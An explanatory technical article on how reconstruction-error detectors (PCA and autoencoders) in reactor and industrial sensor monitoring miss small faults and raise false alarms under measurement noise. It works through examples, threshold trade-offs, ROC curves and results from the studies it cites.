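# Reconstruction-error anomaly detection under measurement noise: missed events and false alarms in safety monitoring

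## How does a reconstruction-error detector work?

Reconstruction-error anomaly detection finds faults in power plants, engines and other equipment with many sensors. Engineers fit a model to readings from normal operation so that it can compress a set of readings into a few numbers and rebuild the set closely from them. The model is less accurate at rebuilding readings that break the normal patterns. The reconstruction error is a single number that measures how far the rebuilt values are from the measured ones, and the detector raises an alarm when this number exceeds a threshold. Because no sensor is exact, normal readings also produce some error, and a threshold high enough to allow for it can miss small faults.

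### Why the model learns from normal data alone

PUR-1 is a research reactor at Purdue University whose monitoring software can record more than 2,000 signals, including four from radiation monitors around the reactor room. A high reading from the monitor at the reactor pool is ordinary at full power but worrying when the reactor is almost off, so no single limit on that monitor suits both situations. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, therefore trained one detector on the four radiation signals together with two measures of the reactor's power.

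An older example shows that separate limits on each measurement can miss an abnormal lot. In *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, MacGregor and Kourti (1995) plotted two quality measurements of an industrial product that are strongly correlated (−0.94), so when one is high the other is nearly always low. One lot drew a customer complaint even though it was within the 99% limits on each measurement's own chart, and the same customer had accepted other lots much further from target. When the two measurements were plotted against each other, the lot the customer complained about lay clearly outside the ellipse that encloses 99% of normal production.

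A program could learn such combinations from labelled examples of each fault, but a well-run plant supplies very few. Vasili and colleagues had plenty of normal data, ten runs of about an hour and a half each from start-up to shutdown, but had to create their test faults by altering a 300-second normal recording. Training on normal data alone also means engineers need not list every possible fault in advance, but it ties the model to the conditions in that data. Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warn that the output of a nonlinear model of this kind cannot be trusted once the plant moves into conditions it has not been in before.

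### From readings to alarm

An invented reactor with three sensors illustrates the computation. Its power averages 60% of full power, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Its coolant temperature averages 35 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the radiation above its pool averages 12 units, with a standard deviation of 4. All three rise and fall together.

The first step is to scale the readings, because otherwise the sensor with the largest numbers would dominate the error. The usual way is to subtract each sensor's normal average and divide by its standard deviation. Readings of 80%, 40.5 °C and 15.6 units become 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Vasili and colleagues instead mapped each signal onto the range from zero to one, using its lowest and highest values over three years of operation.

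Many detectors then cut the data into time windows, because a single instant does not show whether a reading is rising or oscillating. The PUR-1 detector uses the last 20 seconds of its six signals, which is 120 numbers, and moves the window forward one second at a time. The invented reactor does not need windows.

Next comes compression. Three sensors that move together carry roughly one number's worth of information, and here that number can be their average, 1.0. The reconstruction hands this average back as the estimate for every sensor. Subtracting the estimates from the readings leaves a residual for each sensor: 0.0, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean squared error combines them:

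$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the scaled reading of sensor $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction and $n$ the number of values. For this moment $E = (0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 \approx 0.007$. Suppose the engineers have run the same computation on calibration data, normal readings that they kept out of training, and have put the threshold at 0.05 because hardly any normal moment exceeds it. (Choosing that figure well is a problem of its own.)

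| Moment | Scaled readings | Reconstruction | Residuals | Error | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 each | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.007 | no |
| Radiation monitor reads 10 where 16 is right | 1.0, 1.0, −0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.500 | yes |
| Radiation monitor reads 0.8 units too low | 1.0, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.93 each | 0.07, 0.17, −0.23 | 0.029 | no |

In the second row, each reading is normal by itself. The radiation reading of ten units is only half a standard deviation below average, and the alarm comes entirely from its mismatch with power and temperature. The two healthy sensors also have residuals of 0.5, because the bad reading lowered the average that the model uses to rebuild all three readings. Hines and colleagues call this effect spillover. It makes the faulty sensor harder to identify from the residuals. The third row shows a real fault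 that raises no alarm.

Detectors differ in how they compute the error and when they confirm a fault. The LSTM autoencoder in *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) averages the absolute residuals, which keeps the error in the sensor's units and gives occasional spikes less weight than squaring would. In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes through faults, the monitor confirms a fault only after the error exceeds the limit for three consecutive samples.

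### PCA and the autoencoder

Averaging three equally correlated sensors is the simplest case of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the weighted combination of the scaled readings that varies most in normal operation, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Engineers keep the first few and discard the rest. If the columns of a matrix $P$ hold the weights of the combinations they keep, the reconstruction of a reading $x$ is

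$$\hat{x} = P P^{\top} x$$

The kept combinations span a flat surface through the cloud of normal readings, and the reconstruction is the nearest point on that surface. Process engineers add up the squared residuals without dividing by $n$ to get the squared distance from the reading to the surface, which they call the squared prediction error, or Q. Leger, Garland and colleagues, in *Comparison of Multivariate and Univariate Statistical Process Control and Monitoring Methods*, found that two combinations were adequate to describe a simple process with 11 measured variables, so an operator could follow two charts instead of 11. One chart tracks the squared prediction error, and the other, Hotelling's T², tracks how far a reading has moved along the surface.

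An autoencoder replaces PCA's flat surface with one that can bend. It is a neural network with a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. The layers before the bottleneck (the encoder) compress the input, and the layers after it (the decoder) rebuild it. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the difference between input and output over the normal data. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks* (Kramer, 1991) explains how this relates to PCA. Both methods minimise the same sum of squared residuals, and a network whose only hidden layer is a linear bottleneck is equivalent to PCA. Nonlinear layers on either side of the bottleneck let the model follow curved relations, such as radiation that rises steeply with power and then levels off, where PCA would leave large residuals even in normal operation.

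How much nonlinearity a network needs is less clear. Kramer found that a network with a single nonlinear layer often does no better than PCA, and argued for three hidden layers. Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck argued in *Nonlinear Autoencoding is not Equivalent to PCA* that networks with a nonlinear hidden layer behave differently from PCA and can outperform it, including at classification.

A network can also have too many nodes, in which case it begins to fit the random variations in its training data. Kramer suggests checking for this by training on half the data and treating the network as too big if its average error on the other half is at least twice that on the training half. When a detector's network is too big, its errors on the training data are smaller than those that new normal readings will produce, so a threshold based on them will be too low.

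### Noise and other sensor errors

Measurement noise is the random difference between a sensor's reading and the quantity it measures. For example, a thermometer in water at a steady 40 °C might read 39.9, then 40.2, then 40.0. Radiation detectors also have counting noise, because the particles they count arrive at random. If a detector registers $N$ counts on average, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{N}$. This is 10% of the average at 100 counts and 1% at 10,000, so the relative noise is highest when radiation is low.

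Measurement noise keeps the average reconstruction error above zero. If each scaled reading of the invented reactor carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model is otherwise perfect, the average error is $0.1^2 \times 2/3 \approx 0.007$. The factor is two thirds because the reconstruction follows the noise in one of the three directions in which the readings can vary, leaving residuals only in the other two. Under these assumptions, about one normal moment in 1,800 exceeds the threshold of 0.05. About one in 76 produces an error at least as large as the 0.029 of the small fault in the table, so nobody could tell such a moment from the fault by the error alone.

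Other sensor errors are not random in this sense. A bias is a constant offset, and drift is an offset that grows slowly. In a dropout, the sensor delivers nothing for a while or repeats an old value. A detector may well be meant to find these errors. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a study from Argonne National Laboratory, includes drift with dropouts and a gradual loss of sensor precision among the artificial disturbances that detectors have to catch. But null values, outliers and fluctuations also turn up in ordinary recordings from PUR-1, according to Vasili and colleagues, and operators add to the spread because each handles the reactor a little differently under the same circumstances. Normal variability is the whole range of readings that a fault-free plant produces, and it comes from noise, process fluctuation, operating mode (start-up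 or full power, for instance) and operators' habits.

### Two kinds of mistake

A detector makes a mistake when it raises an alarm in normal operation, a false alarm, or when an abnormal event passes without one, a missed event. Suppose engineers test a detector on 10,000 normal samples and 200 abnormal ones, a sample being one reading or one window:

| | Detector flags the sample | Detector does not flag it |
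|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (10,000 samples) | 100, false alarms | 9,900, correct |
| Abnormal event (200 samples) | 150, correct | 50, missed |

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of abnormal samples that it flags, here 75%. Raising the threshold lowers both.

Studies that count events instead of samples can report quite different figures for the same test. If the 200 abnormal samples come from four faults of 50 samples each, and the detector flags part of every fault, its detection rate by event is 100%. If it flags all of three faults and none of the fourth, the rate is 75%.

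### From control charts to deep networks

In 1979 Jackson and Mudholkar published tests for whether the PCA residuals of a single observation are unusually large. Such tests later became attractive because, as Kresta, MacGregor and Marlin (1991) observed in *Multivariate statistical monitoring of process operating performance*, plant computers were collecting hundreds to thousands of values every few seconds while operators typically looked at only a few. By the early 1990s, comparing squared prediction error with limits from a normal reference period had become an established way to monitor chemical plants. Neural versions soon followed. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995) trained a network to reconstruct the spectra of healthy electric motors. Its errors were small for healthy motors and larger for a motor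 with a fault.

Nuclear plants recalibrated their instruments by hand at every refuelling stop, yet typically fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 instruments needed correction, according to Hines and colleagues. On-line monitoring continuously compares each instrument with an estimate from related signals, so technicians need to attend only to those that have drifted. Argonne National Laboratory developed one such system, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique, and first demonstrated it on its experimental reactor EBR-II. At the Crystal River 3 power station in Florida, it detected a sluggish level sensor about three months before operators noticed anything. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, then published *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance* (Davis and colleagues, 1998), which asked the NRC to accept the approach as grounds for less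 frequent calibration. The NRC accepted the concept in 2000 but set 14 requirements for each plant to meet, several of them about the uncertainty of the model's estimates.

Deep autoencoders are the most recent development in this history. Many contain LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which carry information from one time step to the next and so suit windows of sensor data. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) train one on the first 85% of each simulated aircraft engine's recorded life, assuming that wear shows only later. Other studies cover helicopter engines (*Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance*, 2026) and bridges (*Detecting the Unexpected*, 2026). *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) uses beam data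 from the ARRONAX cyclotron, a particle accelerator in France, and passes the autoencoder's errors to a second algorithm, which separates normal from anomalous data.

PCA is still used for monitoring. OperAItor, from November 2026, applies it to 42 signals from a simulated chemical process, with a model fitted to 3,040 normal samples. In *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* (2026), an autoencoder separated normal from faulty vibration well on recordings from industrial metal cutting, but classical methods were competitive with it on a public data set from a different cutting process. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, and found the neural ones weakest on the real plant. Blakely also points out that most published evidence for learned detectors comes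 from simulators and a few public data sets.

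## How can an abnormal event look normal, and why does that lead to false alarms?

A detector easily catches a fault whose reconstruction error is far above anything that normal operation produces. Vasili and colleagues argue that, because reactor measurements are uncertain, the error of an abnormal event may instead fall within the statistical variability of normal events, which can lead to many false alarms. They make this argument while reviewing earlier autoencoder detectors, to motivate an alternative, and give no figures to support it.

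An abnormal event whose reconstruction error lies in the normal range raises no alarm, so the system misses it. False alarms follow when engineers lower the threshold to catch such events, because normal readings with errors of the same size then cross it too. In the invented reactor, a threshold low enough to catch the small fault would have increased the false alarm rate from one in 1,800 normal moments to one in 76. Noise can also cause false alarms without any change in the threshold, either by chance or because the noise has grown since engineers set the threshold.

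### One radiation monitor

The radiation monitors at PUR-1 use gas-filled Geiger-Müller tubes, which register radiation as separate counts. Each monitor contains a weak radioactive source, so its reading never drops to zero. Suppose that a monitor of this kind registers 100 counts per interval on average in normal operation. Random counts of this kind follow the Poisson distribution, here with a standard deviation of 10. Engineers set the alarm to sound above 130 counts, three standard deviations over the background. If the mean is $\mu$, the probability that the count $N$ in one interval exceeds a threshold $T$ is

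$$P(N > T) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{T} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

For $\mu = 100$ and $T = 130$ this is 0.0017, so about 0.2% of normal intervals raise a false alarm. Now a small leak raises the mean to 120. The probability of exceeding 130 becomes 0.169, which means that the alarm sounds in only about 17% of the intervals during the leak. In the other 83% the count is one that normal operation also produces. Moving the threshold changes both rates:

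| Alarm above | False-alarm rate (mean 100) | Detection rate (mean 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 counts | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| 120 counts | 2.3% | 47.6% |
| 130 counts | 0.17% | 16.9% |
| 140 counts | 0.006% | 3.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 130 to 120 nearly triples the detection rate and multiplies the false alarms by 13. At 110, the monitor flags four out of five leak intervals, but also one in seven normal intervals. At 140, it raises almost no false alarms but misses almost all leak intervals. With the threshold at 130, a leak would have to raise the average to about 160 counts for the monitor to flag 99% of the intervals. These figures are for single intervals. A lasting leak gives the monitor many intervals in which to detect it, and longer counting times reduce the noise relative to the leak.

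When the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed), two formulas cover every case of this kind. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses them for a residual whose mean is zero in healthy equipment and $\mu_f$ during a fault, with an alarm on deviations in either direction:

$$p_{\text{false alarm}} = 2Q\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p_{\text{detection}} = Q\!\left(\frac{\gamma-\mu_f}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{\gamma+\mu_f}{\sigma}\right)$$

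Here $\gamma$ is the threshold, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $Q(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Only the ratios to $\sigma$ matter, so halving the noise helps as much as doubling the fault. In the study's example of 100,000 channels tested once a second, limiting chance alarms to one in ten days across all channels requires a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations. According to the study, slowly developing faults become hard to detect at that level. By its formula, a fault that shifts the residual by three standard deviations would cross the threshold in roughly one test out of 13,000.

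### The limit that no threshold removes

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the curve always contains two trivial points. A detector that never raises an alarm has both rates at zero, and one that always does has both at 100%. The four rows of the table are points between these two.

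Many studies reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The radiation monitor has an AUC of about 0.91, even though it misses five leak intervals out of six at its threshold of 130. The AUC is high because it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those that no plant would accept. The curve alone also does not determine where to put the threshold. As *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) points out, that also depends on how common the events are and how serious a missed event is compared with a false alarm.

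A cleverer rule for the same counts would not improve the table. The proof rests on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed count during the leak divided by its probability in normal operation:

$$\Lambda(k) = \frac{e^{-120}\,120^k/k!}{e^{-100}\,100^k/k!} = e^{-20}\cdot 1.2^{k}$$

A count of 115, for example, is 2.6 times as probable with the leak as without it, so its likelihood ratio is 2.6. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a rule that raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a cut-off has the highest detection rate possible for its false-alarm rate.

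Suppose engineers set a limit on the false-alarm rate and must choose which counts raise an alarm. Raising an alarm at exactly 131 counts adds 0.044 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and 2.1 points to the detection rate, 49 times as much. At 121 counts, the gain in detection is only about eight times the increase in false alarms. A rule that skips 131 and instead accepts the same increase in false alarms at 121 therefore detects less. The best rule starts with the counts that have the highest ratio of added detection to added false alarms, and works downwards until it reaches the limit. Because this ratio, $\Lambda$, grows with the count, the best rule is simply a threshold on the count.

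The detection rates in the table are therefore the highest possible from one interval at those false-alarm rates. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) explains that, by this lemma, the ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio test lies on or above that of any other rule. An autoencoder that receives the same count can at best match that test.

The limit depends on what is measured, so adding a second signal that also responds to the leak would shift it by making the two situations easier to tell apart. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) extends the reasoning to linear systems driven by Gaussian noise, where the structure of a deviation matters as well as its magnitude.

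The lemma also assumes that the engineers know exactly how the readings behave during the fault, but in anomaly detection they don't have that knowledge in advance. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a particle-physics paper, explains that when the anomaly could be any of several things, no single test is the most powerful against all of them.

In the radiation monitor, a model trained only on the normal background reconstructs every reading as 100, so its squared error, $(k-100)^2$, is the same for 70 counts as for 130. If the engineers allow deviations of up to 31 counts either way, the false-alarm rate is again 0.17%, but the detection rate for the leak falls from 16.9% to 14.7% because some of the false alarms now come from low counts. However, the detector also flags about one interval in ten if a failing tube lowers the mean to 80, a fault the rule for leaks would almost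 never catch.

### Overlap that a poor score adds

Normal and abnormal readings can have similar reconstruction errors even when another score computed from the same measurements could separate them much better. Training does little to prevent this. It lowers the error on normal data, which reduces false alarms, but *Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Sound based on Deep Learning* (2018) points out that it ignores the error on abnormal data, so the detection rate need not rise. The paper's remedy is to simulate abnormal sounds, defined as everything outside the normal ones, and to train the autoencoder for the highest detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) demonstrates an extreme case, in which an autoencoder reproduces an input far from all its training data with zero error.

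Researchers can find out how much of an overlap comes from the score by applying several scores to the same noisy data. Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, did this with simulated spectra of planets around other stars, which record how much starlight a planet blocks at 52 wavelengths. Normal planets had practically no detectable carbon dioxide in their atmospheres, and in anomalous ones it made up more than 5% of the trace gases. The researchers added Gaussian noise of 10, 20, 30 and 50 parts per million (ppm) to noise-free spectra, trained an autoencoder on the normal ones, and compared its reconstruction error with other scores. The encoder compresses each spectrum to eight numbers, and one of the other scores measures how far these are from the nearest of ten typical normal points.

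| Added noise | AUC of the reconstruction error | AUC of the distance between compressed spectra |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ppm | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 20 ppm | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| 30 ppm | 0.893 | 0.982 |
| 50 ppm | 0.791 | 0.954 |

Each row uses the same noise level for both scores, so at 50 ppm most of the overlap in the reconstruction error comes from the choice of score. One likely cause is that the error adds up the noise from all 52 wavelengths, including those that carbon dioxide does not affect. The other score declines as well, and some of that decline may be unavoidable. The experiment cannot show how much, because a better score might exist. The reconstruction error did slightly better at 10 ppm, and Roman and colleagues found no method that was best under all conditions. They also tested only one kind of anomaly.

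Such comparisons mean little when the scores operate at different false-alarm rates. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* (2025) compared PCA with an autoencoder on simulated sensors, one of which had a shift in its mean. PCA was more sensitive, which could lead to false positives when anomalies were few, while the autoencoder was more robust in that case. Two thresholds on a single score would produce the same contrast, so this result alone does not show that either model is better at separating normal from abnormal data.

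### When the noise changes after calibration

A threshold fits the noise that was present when the engineers chose it. *Health Monitoring of Industrial Machines Using Scene-Aware Threshold Selection* (Singh, Arvind and Rajan, 2021) examines what happens when the noise then grows, using ten-second recordings of fans, pumps, valves and slide rails mixed with real factory noise. The machine's sound had about four times the power of the noise in the clearest recordings, equal power in the next set and a quarter of it in the noisiest.

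In one study, researchers trained an autoencoder on the clearest recordings of healthy machines and calculated a threshold from other, equally clear recordings. When they applied this threshold to noisier recordings, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both approached 100%, because factory noise alone raised the reconstruction errors of healthy machines above the threshold. They then calculated a threshold for each noise level and added a small network that recognises the surroundings and picks the matching threshold. For most machines, this brought both rates close to those obtained with the threshold for the correct noise level.

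The overlap remained because changing the threshold does not change the AUC. As the noise increased, the AUC for fans fell from 0.92 to 0.83 and then to 0.65. For valves it fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and then to 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Some of that loss may have occurred because Singh and colleagues trained the model only on the clearest recordings.

In a more recent simulation, a fixed threshold caused nearly all the false alarms. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks*, modelled 200 wireless sensors for 24 hours, with noise power that varied 16-fold within each hour. An autoencoder with a fixed threshold detected 99.7% of the events, but it raised 1,144 false alarms per hour on each sensor, out of about 2,800 short stretches of signal examined. Their own method, which keeps only the frequencies at which events occur, averages over three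 stretches and adjusts its threshold to the noise, detected every event without a false alarm. The task was easy, however, because the simulated events had about eight times the amplitude of the noise within those frequencies, so events and noise hardly overlapped once the threshold followed the noise.

The kind of noise matters too. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, report that brief noise or jitter in a sensor can make the scores of current detectors spike in normal operation. They took detectors trained without added noise and tested them with it on three benchmark data sets. In one series of tests they replaced between 1% and 20% of the values with extreme ones. In the other they added autocorrelated noise, in which half of each disturbance carries over to the next reading, at increasing strength. The autocorrelated noise reduced the detectors' performance far more. Hojjati and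 Armanfard attribute this to the slow drift it introduces, which resembles that of an ageing or badly calibrated sensor. The performance of their own detector, which they had trained against deliberately unfavourable gaps in the data, declined more slowly.

Two earlier experiments used simulated nuclear data. Mena, Borrelli and Kerby (2024) treated noise as the anomaly to detect, as a stand-in for falsified readings. At the highest noise level, their autoencoder missed only 13 of 13,884 altered points. But only 73.76% of the points it flagged were altered, so it must also have flagged about 4,900 unaltered points. The researchers then reduced the noise three times, and performance worsened each time as the altered points moved closer to the normal ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.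 Their score fell from 100% on data without noise to 94.58% with noise, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues, 2026).

### Minor events in a working plant

Recordings from real plants contain disturbances that nobody designed for a test. Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, analysed 63 days of minute-by-minute readings from an industrial plant that makes ethylene and propylene. They used plant records and the judgement of the plant's experts to identify six kinds of event. The two major ones were a shutdown of about two weeks and the start-up after it. The four minor ones were periods when the cold section of the plant was too warm, periods when it was too cold, a cut in the production rate and a rapid increase in it.

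PCA and an autoencoder were each used to compute one reconstruction error for every overlapping one-day window of the record. Both errors rose clearly during the shutdown and the start-up, but neither had distinct peaks at the minor events. The autoencoder's ability to follow curved relations made little difference. A planned shutdown is part of normal operation, so both detectors responded most strongly to events the staff already knew about. The minor events came without notice, and such events can grow into major ones.

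The long windows are one possible explanation. The period of low temperature lasted 40 minutes, less than 3% of a day, so it would add little to a whole day's error even if it stood out clearly at the time. But one of the warm periods lasted 2,064 minutes, longer than a window, and it didn't stand out either.

The measurements did contain traces of these events. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated each window as a landscape, with the readings as heights, and described its shape by counting connected regions and holes at successive levels. The shapes from the minor events mostly looked like those from normal operation. But when a neural network learned how the shapes change over time, the predicted rate of change peaked around the minor events as well as the major ones. This suggests that the reconstruction error had discarded usable information, though an ROC curve would be stronger evidence.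 Mukherjee and colleagues compared peaks in plots with the dates of known events and reported no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the new score would peak on an ordinary day.

Detectors based on physical equations also miss small faults that fall within normal variation. In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector on a simulated farm of seven floating wind turbines. It predicts each turbine's measurements from a simplified model of its mechanics and aerodynamics, and accounts for the model's uncertainty. The designers prioritized a low false-alarm rate and achieved about 0.08%. The detector missed three of the nine fault events, one of them because the deviation was within the normal variability of the residuals.

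Measurement mistakes can also make a healthy plant look abnormal. At SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa, staff push copper wires into the core by hand, let the neutrons activate them and then measure the radioactivity along each wire to map the neutron distribution. Kgolobe and colleagues trained autoencoders to find the profiles of wires that staff had inserted incorrectly, and these worked better for positions in the centre of the core than at its edge. An incorrectly inserted wire can produce a profile that resembles a real anomaly in the core. A large reconstruction error then correctly marks the profile as unusual, but does not show whether the wire or the reactor is at fault.

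## Which faults does the reconstruction error fail to show?

Some faults change the readings but barely change the reconstruction error, unlike the incorrectly inserted wire at SAFARI-1, which produces a large error. When the detector adds up the residuals of all sensors, noise from the healthy sensors can outweigh the residual of a faulty one. A fault can also make the readings of several sensors change together in the way they normally do. Finally, a neural network may reproduce abnormal readings accurately, although detection relies on it reconstructing them badly.

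### One faulty sensor among twenty

Take an invented plant with 20 sensors whose readings, apart from noise, follow from five underlying quantities such as power and coolant flow. A PCA model with five components captures this normal variation completely. Each scaled reading also carries independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. (Real sensors differ in their noise, and a detector has to allow for that.)

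A set of readings is then $x = Pt + e$, where $t$ holds the values of the five components and $e$ the noise. Subtracting the reconstruction $PP^{\top}x$ gives the residual:

$$x - PP^{\top}x = (I - PP^{\top})(Pt + e) = (I - PP^{\top})\,e$$

The term with $t$ drops out because the model rebuilds anything made of its own components exactly, so only noise remains, whatever the plant is doing. Some of the noise disappears too. The reconstruction follows it in five directions, which leaves 15 independent directions in which the residual can vary. Measured along these directions and divided by $\sigma$, the residual is a list of 15 independent standard normal numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{15}$. The sum of their squares is the squared prediction error $Q$ in units of $\sigma^2$, and by definition it follows the chi-squared distribution with 15 degrees of freedom:

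$$\frac{Q}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{15} z_i^2 \sim \chi^2_{15}$$

This sum averages 15, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. One normal sample in 1,000 exceeds 37.7, so engineers who accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1% put the threshold there.

Now one sensor starts to read $3\sigma$ too high. Let $f$ be a list with $3\sigma$ in that sensor's place and zeros everywhere else. The fault adds $(I - PP^{\top})f$ to the residual, so the $z_i$ no longer average zero. The squares of their new averages add up to

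$$\lambda = \frac{f^{\top}(I - PP^{\top})f}{\sigma^2} = 9\,(1 - h)$$

where $h$ is the share of the sensor's own reading that passes into its reconstruction. Over all 20 sensors these shares add up to five, the number of components, so a typical sensor has $h = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 6.75$. The sum of squares now follows the noncentral chi-squared distribution, and $\lambda$ is its noncentrality. Its average rises from 15 to 21.75, which is still far below 37.7. About 3% of the faulty samples exceed the threshold.

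The residual contains more information about the fault than the reconstruction error shows. Engineers who suspected this sensor could examine only the part of the residual that a fault in it would produce. That part is a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of one, and the fault moves its average from 0 to 2.6 (the square root of 6.75). If the engineers know that the sensor can only read too high, a test on this number flags 31% of the faulty samples at the same false-alarm rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test on the residual with that false-alarm rate flags more of them. If the sensor could be wrong in either direction, the test flags 24%.

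Nobody knows in advance which sensor will fail, so a fair comparison includes this test for all 20 sensors. Each test can then produce only a twentieth of the permitted false alarms, so its threshold must be higher.

| Test, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | Flagged if the fault can only be high | Flagged if it can be high or low |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error over all sensors | 3% | 3% |
| Test aimed at the faulty sensor | 31% | 24% |
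| Twenty tests, one for each sensor | 10% | 7% |

Even the 20 tests find at least twice as many faulty samples as the squared error does. The squared error needs a shift of about $5.6\sigma$ to flag half of the faulty samples, compared with $4.7\sigma$ for the 20 tests when they are two-sided. Adding sensors widens the gap. In a plant with 200 sensors and 50 components, the same shift adds 6.75 to the squared error, but the threshold is about 209, and the squared error flags only 0.4% of the faulty samples.

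The squared error is better than separate tests on each sensor at detecting faults that shift many sensors by a small amount. If all 20 sensors shift by one $\sigma$, up or down at random, the squared error flags about 20% of the samples, while the 20 separate tests flag only a few per cent. Replacing the sum with the largest single residual therefore makes isolated sensor faults easier to detect, but at the expense of sensitivity to diffuse ones.

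In a real plant $h$ varies from sensor to sensor, because some quantities are much easier to predict from the other sensors. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, measured the effect on a 12-litre diesel engine. They predicted each of five sensor readings from the engine's speed, its torque and the other four readings, then shifted the readings by increasing amounts. For intake pressure, a shift of 0.2 times the sensor's normal spread was enough to flag 90% of the operating points. For nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, it took a shift of 0.75 times the normal spread, or about 240 parts per million.

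### Faults that keep the normal relations

If a sensor's readings are uncorrelated with those of every other sensor, PCA may give that sensor a component of its own. Then $h$ is one and $\lambda$ is zero, so the model reproduces whatever the sensor reads, and the sensor's residual stays zero however wrong the reading is.

The same holds for any fault that adds to the readings a pattern the components can build. If the fault adds $Pc$, with any five numbers in $c$, the residual is

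$$(I - PP^{\top})(x + Pc) = (I - PP^{\top})\,x$$

and the size of $c$ makes no difference. In the invented reactor with three sensors, suppose all three read one standard deviation too high, so that 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 become 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. The reconstruction moves from 1.0 to 2.0, the residuals are 0.0, 0.1 and −0.1 as before, and the error is the same 0.007. Perhaps the power really has risen by 20 percentage points and nobody ordered it. Perhaps the three sensors share a faulty power supply. The reconstruction error is normal in both cases, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

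Hotelling's T², which tracks movement along the surface, covers part of this problem. *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023) combines it with the squared prediction error in a single index to find faults on power lines. *OperAItor* monitors the two separately, and either can trigger an alarm. But T² responds only when the readings move unusually far from the average. If the reactor is at 80% and all three sensors read the average of 60%, both statistics are as low as they can be.

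Automatic control can also hide a fault. When a heat exchanger slowly clogs, the controller opens the cooling valve further and keeps the temperature at its target, so the temperature readings look normal. This is why the 42 signals in *OperAItor* include the outputs of the eight controllers as well as 34 process measurements. If the model includes the valve signal, an unusually open valve at a normal temperature breaks the relation between the two signals, and the squared prediction error can rise.

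Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, study the problem in electricity grids, where the concern is falsified data. Grid operators measure more power flows and voltages than they need to work out the state of the grid, meaning the voltage and phase angle at each node, and use the surplus to check the data. A program finds the state that best fits the measurements, divides each residual by the standard deviation of that sensor's noise, and adds up the squares. With $m$ measurements and $n$ unknowns, the sum for normal data approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom, the same rule as in the 20-sensor plant. As with PCA, the sum is a squared distance from a surface. Here the surface is curved and consists of all sets of measurements that obey the laws of power flow.

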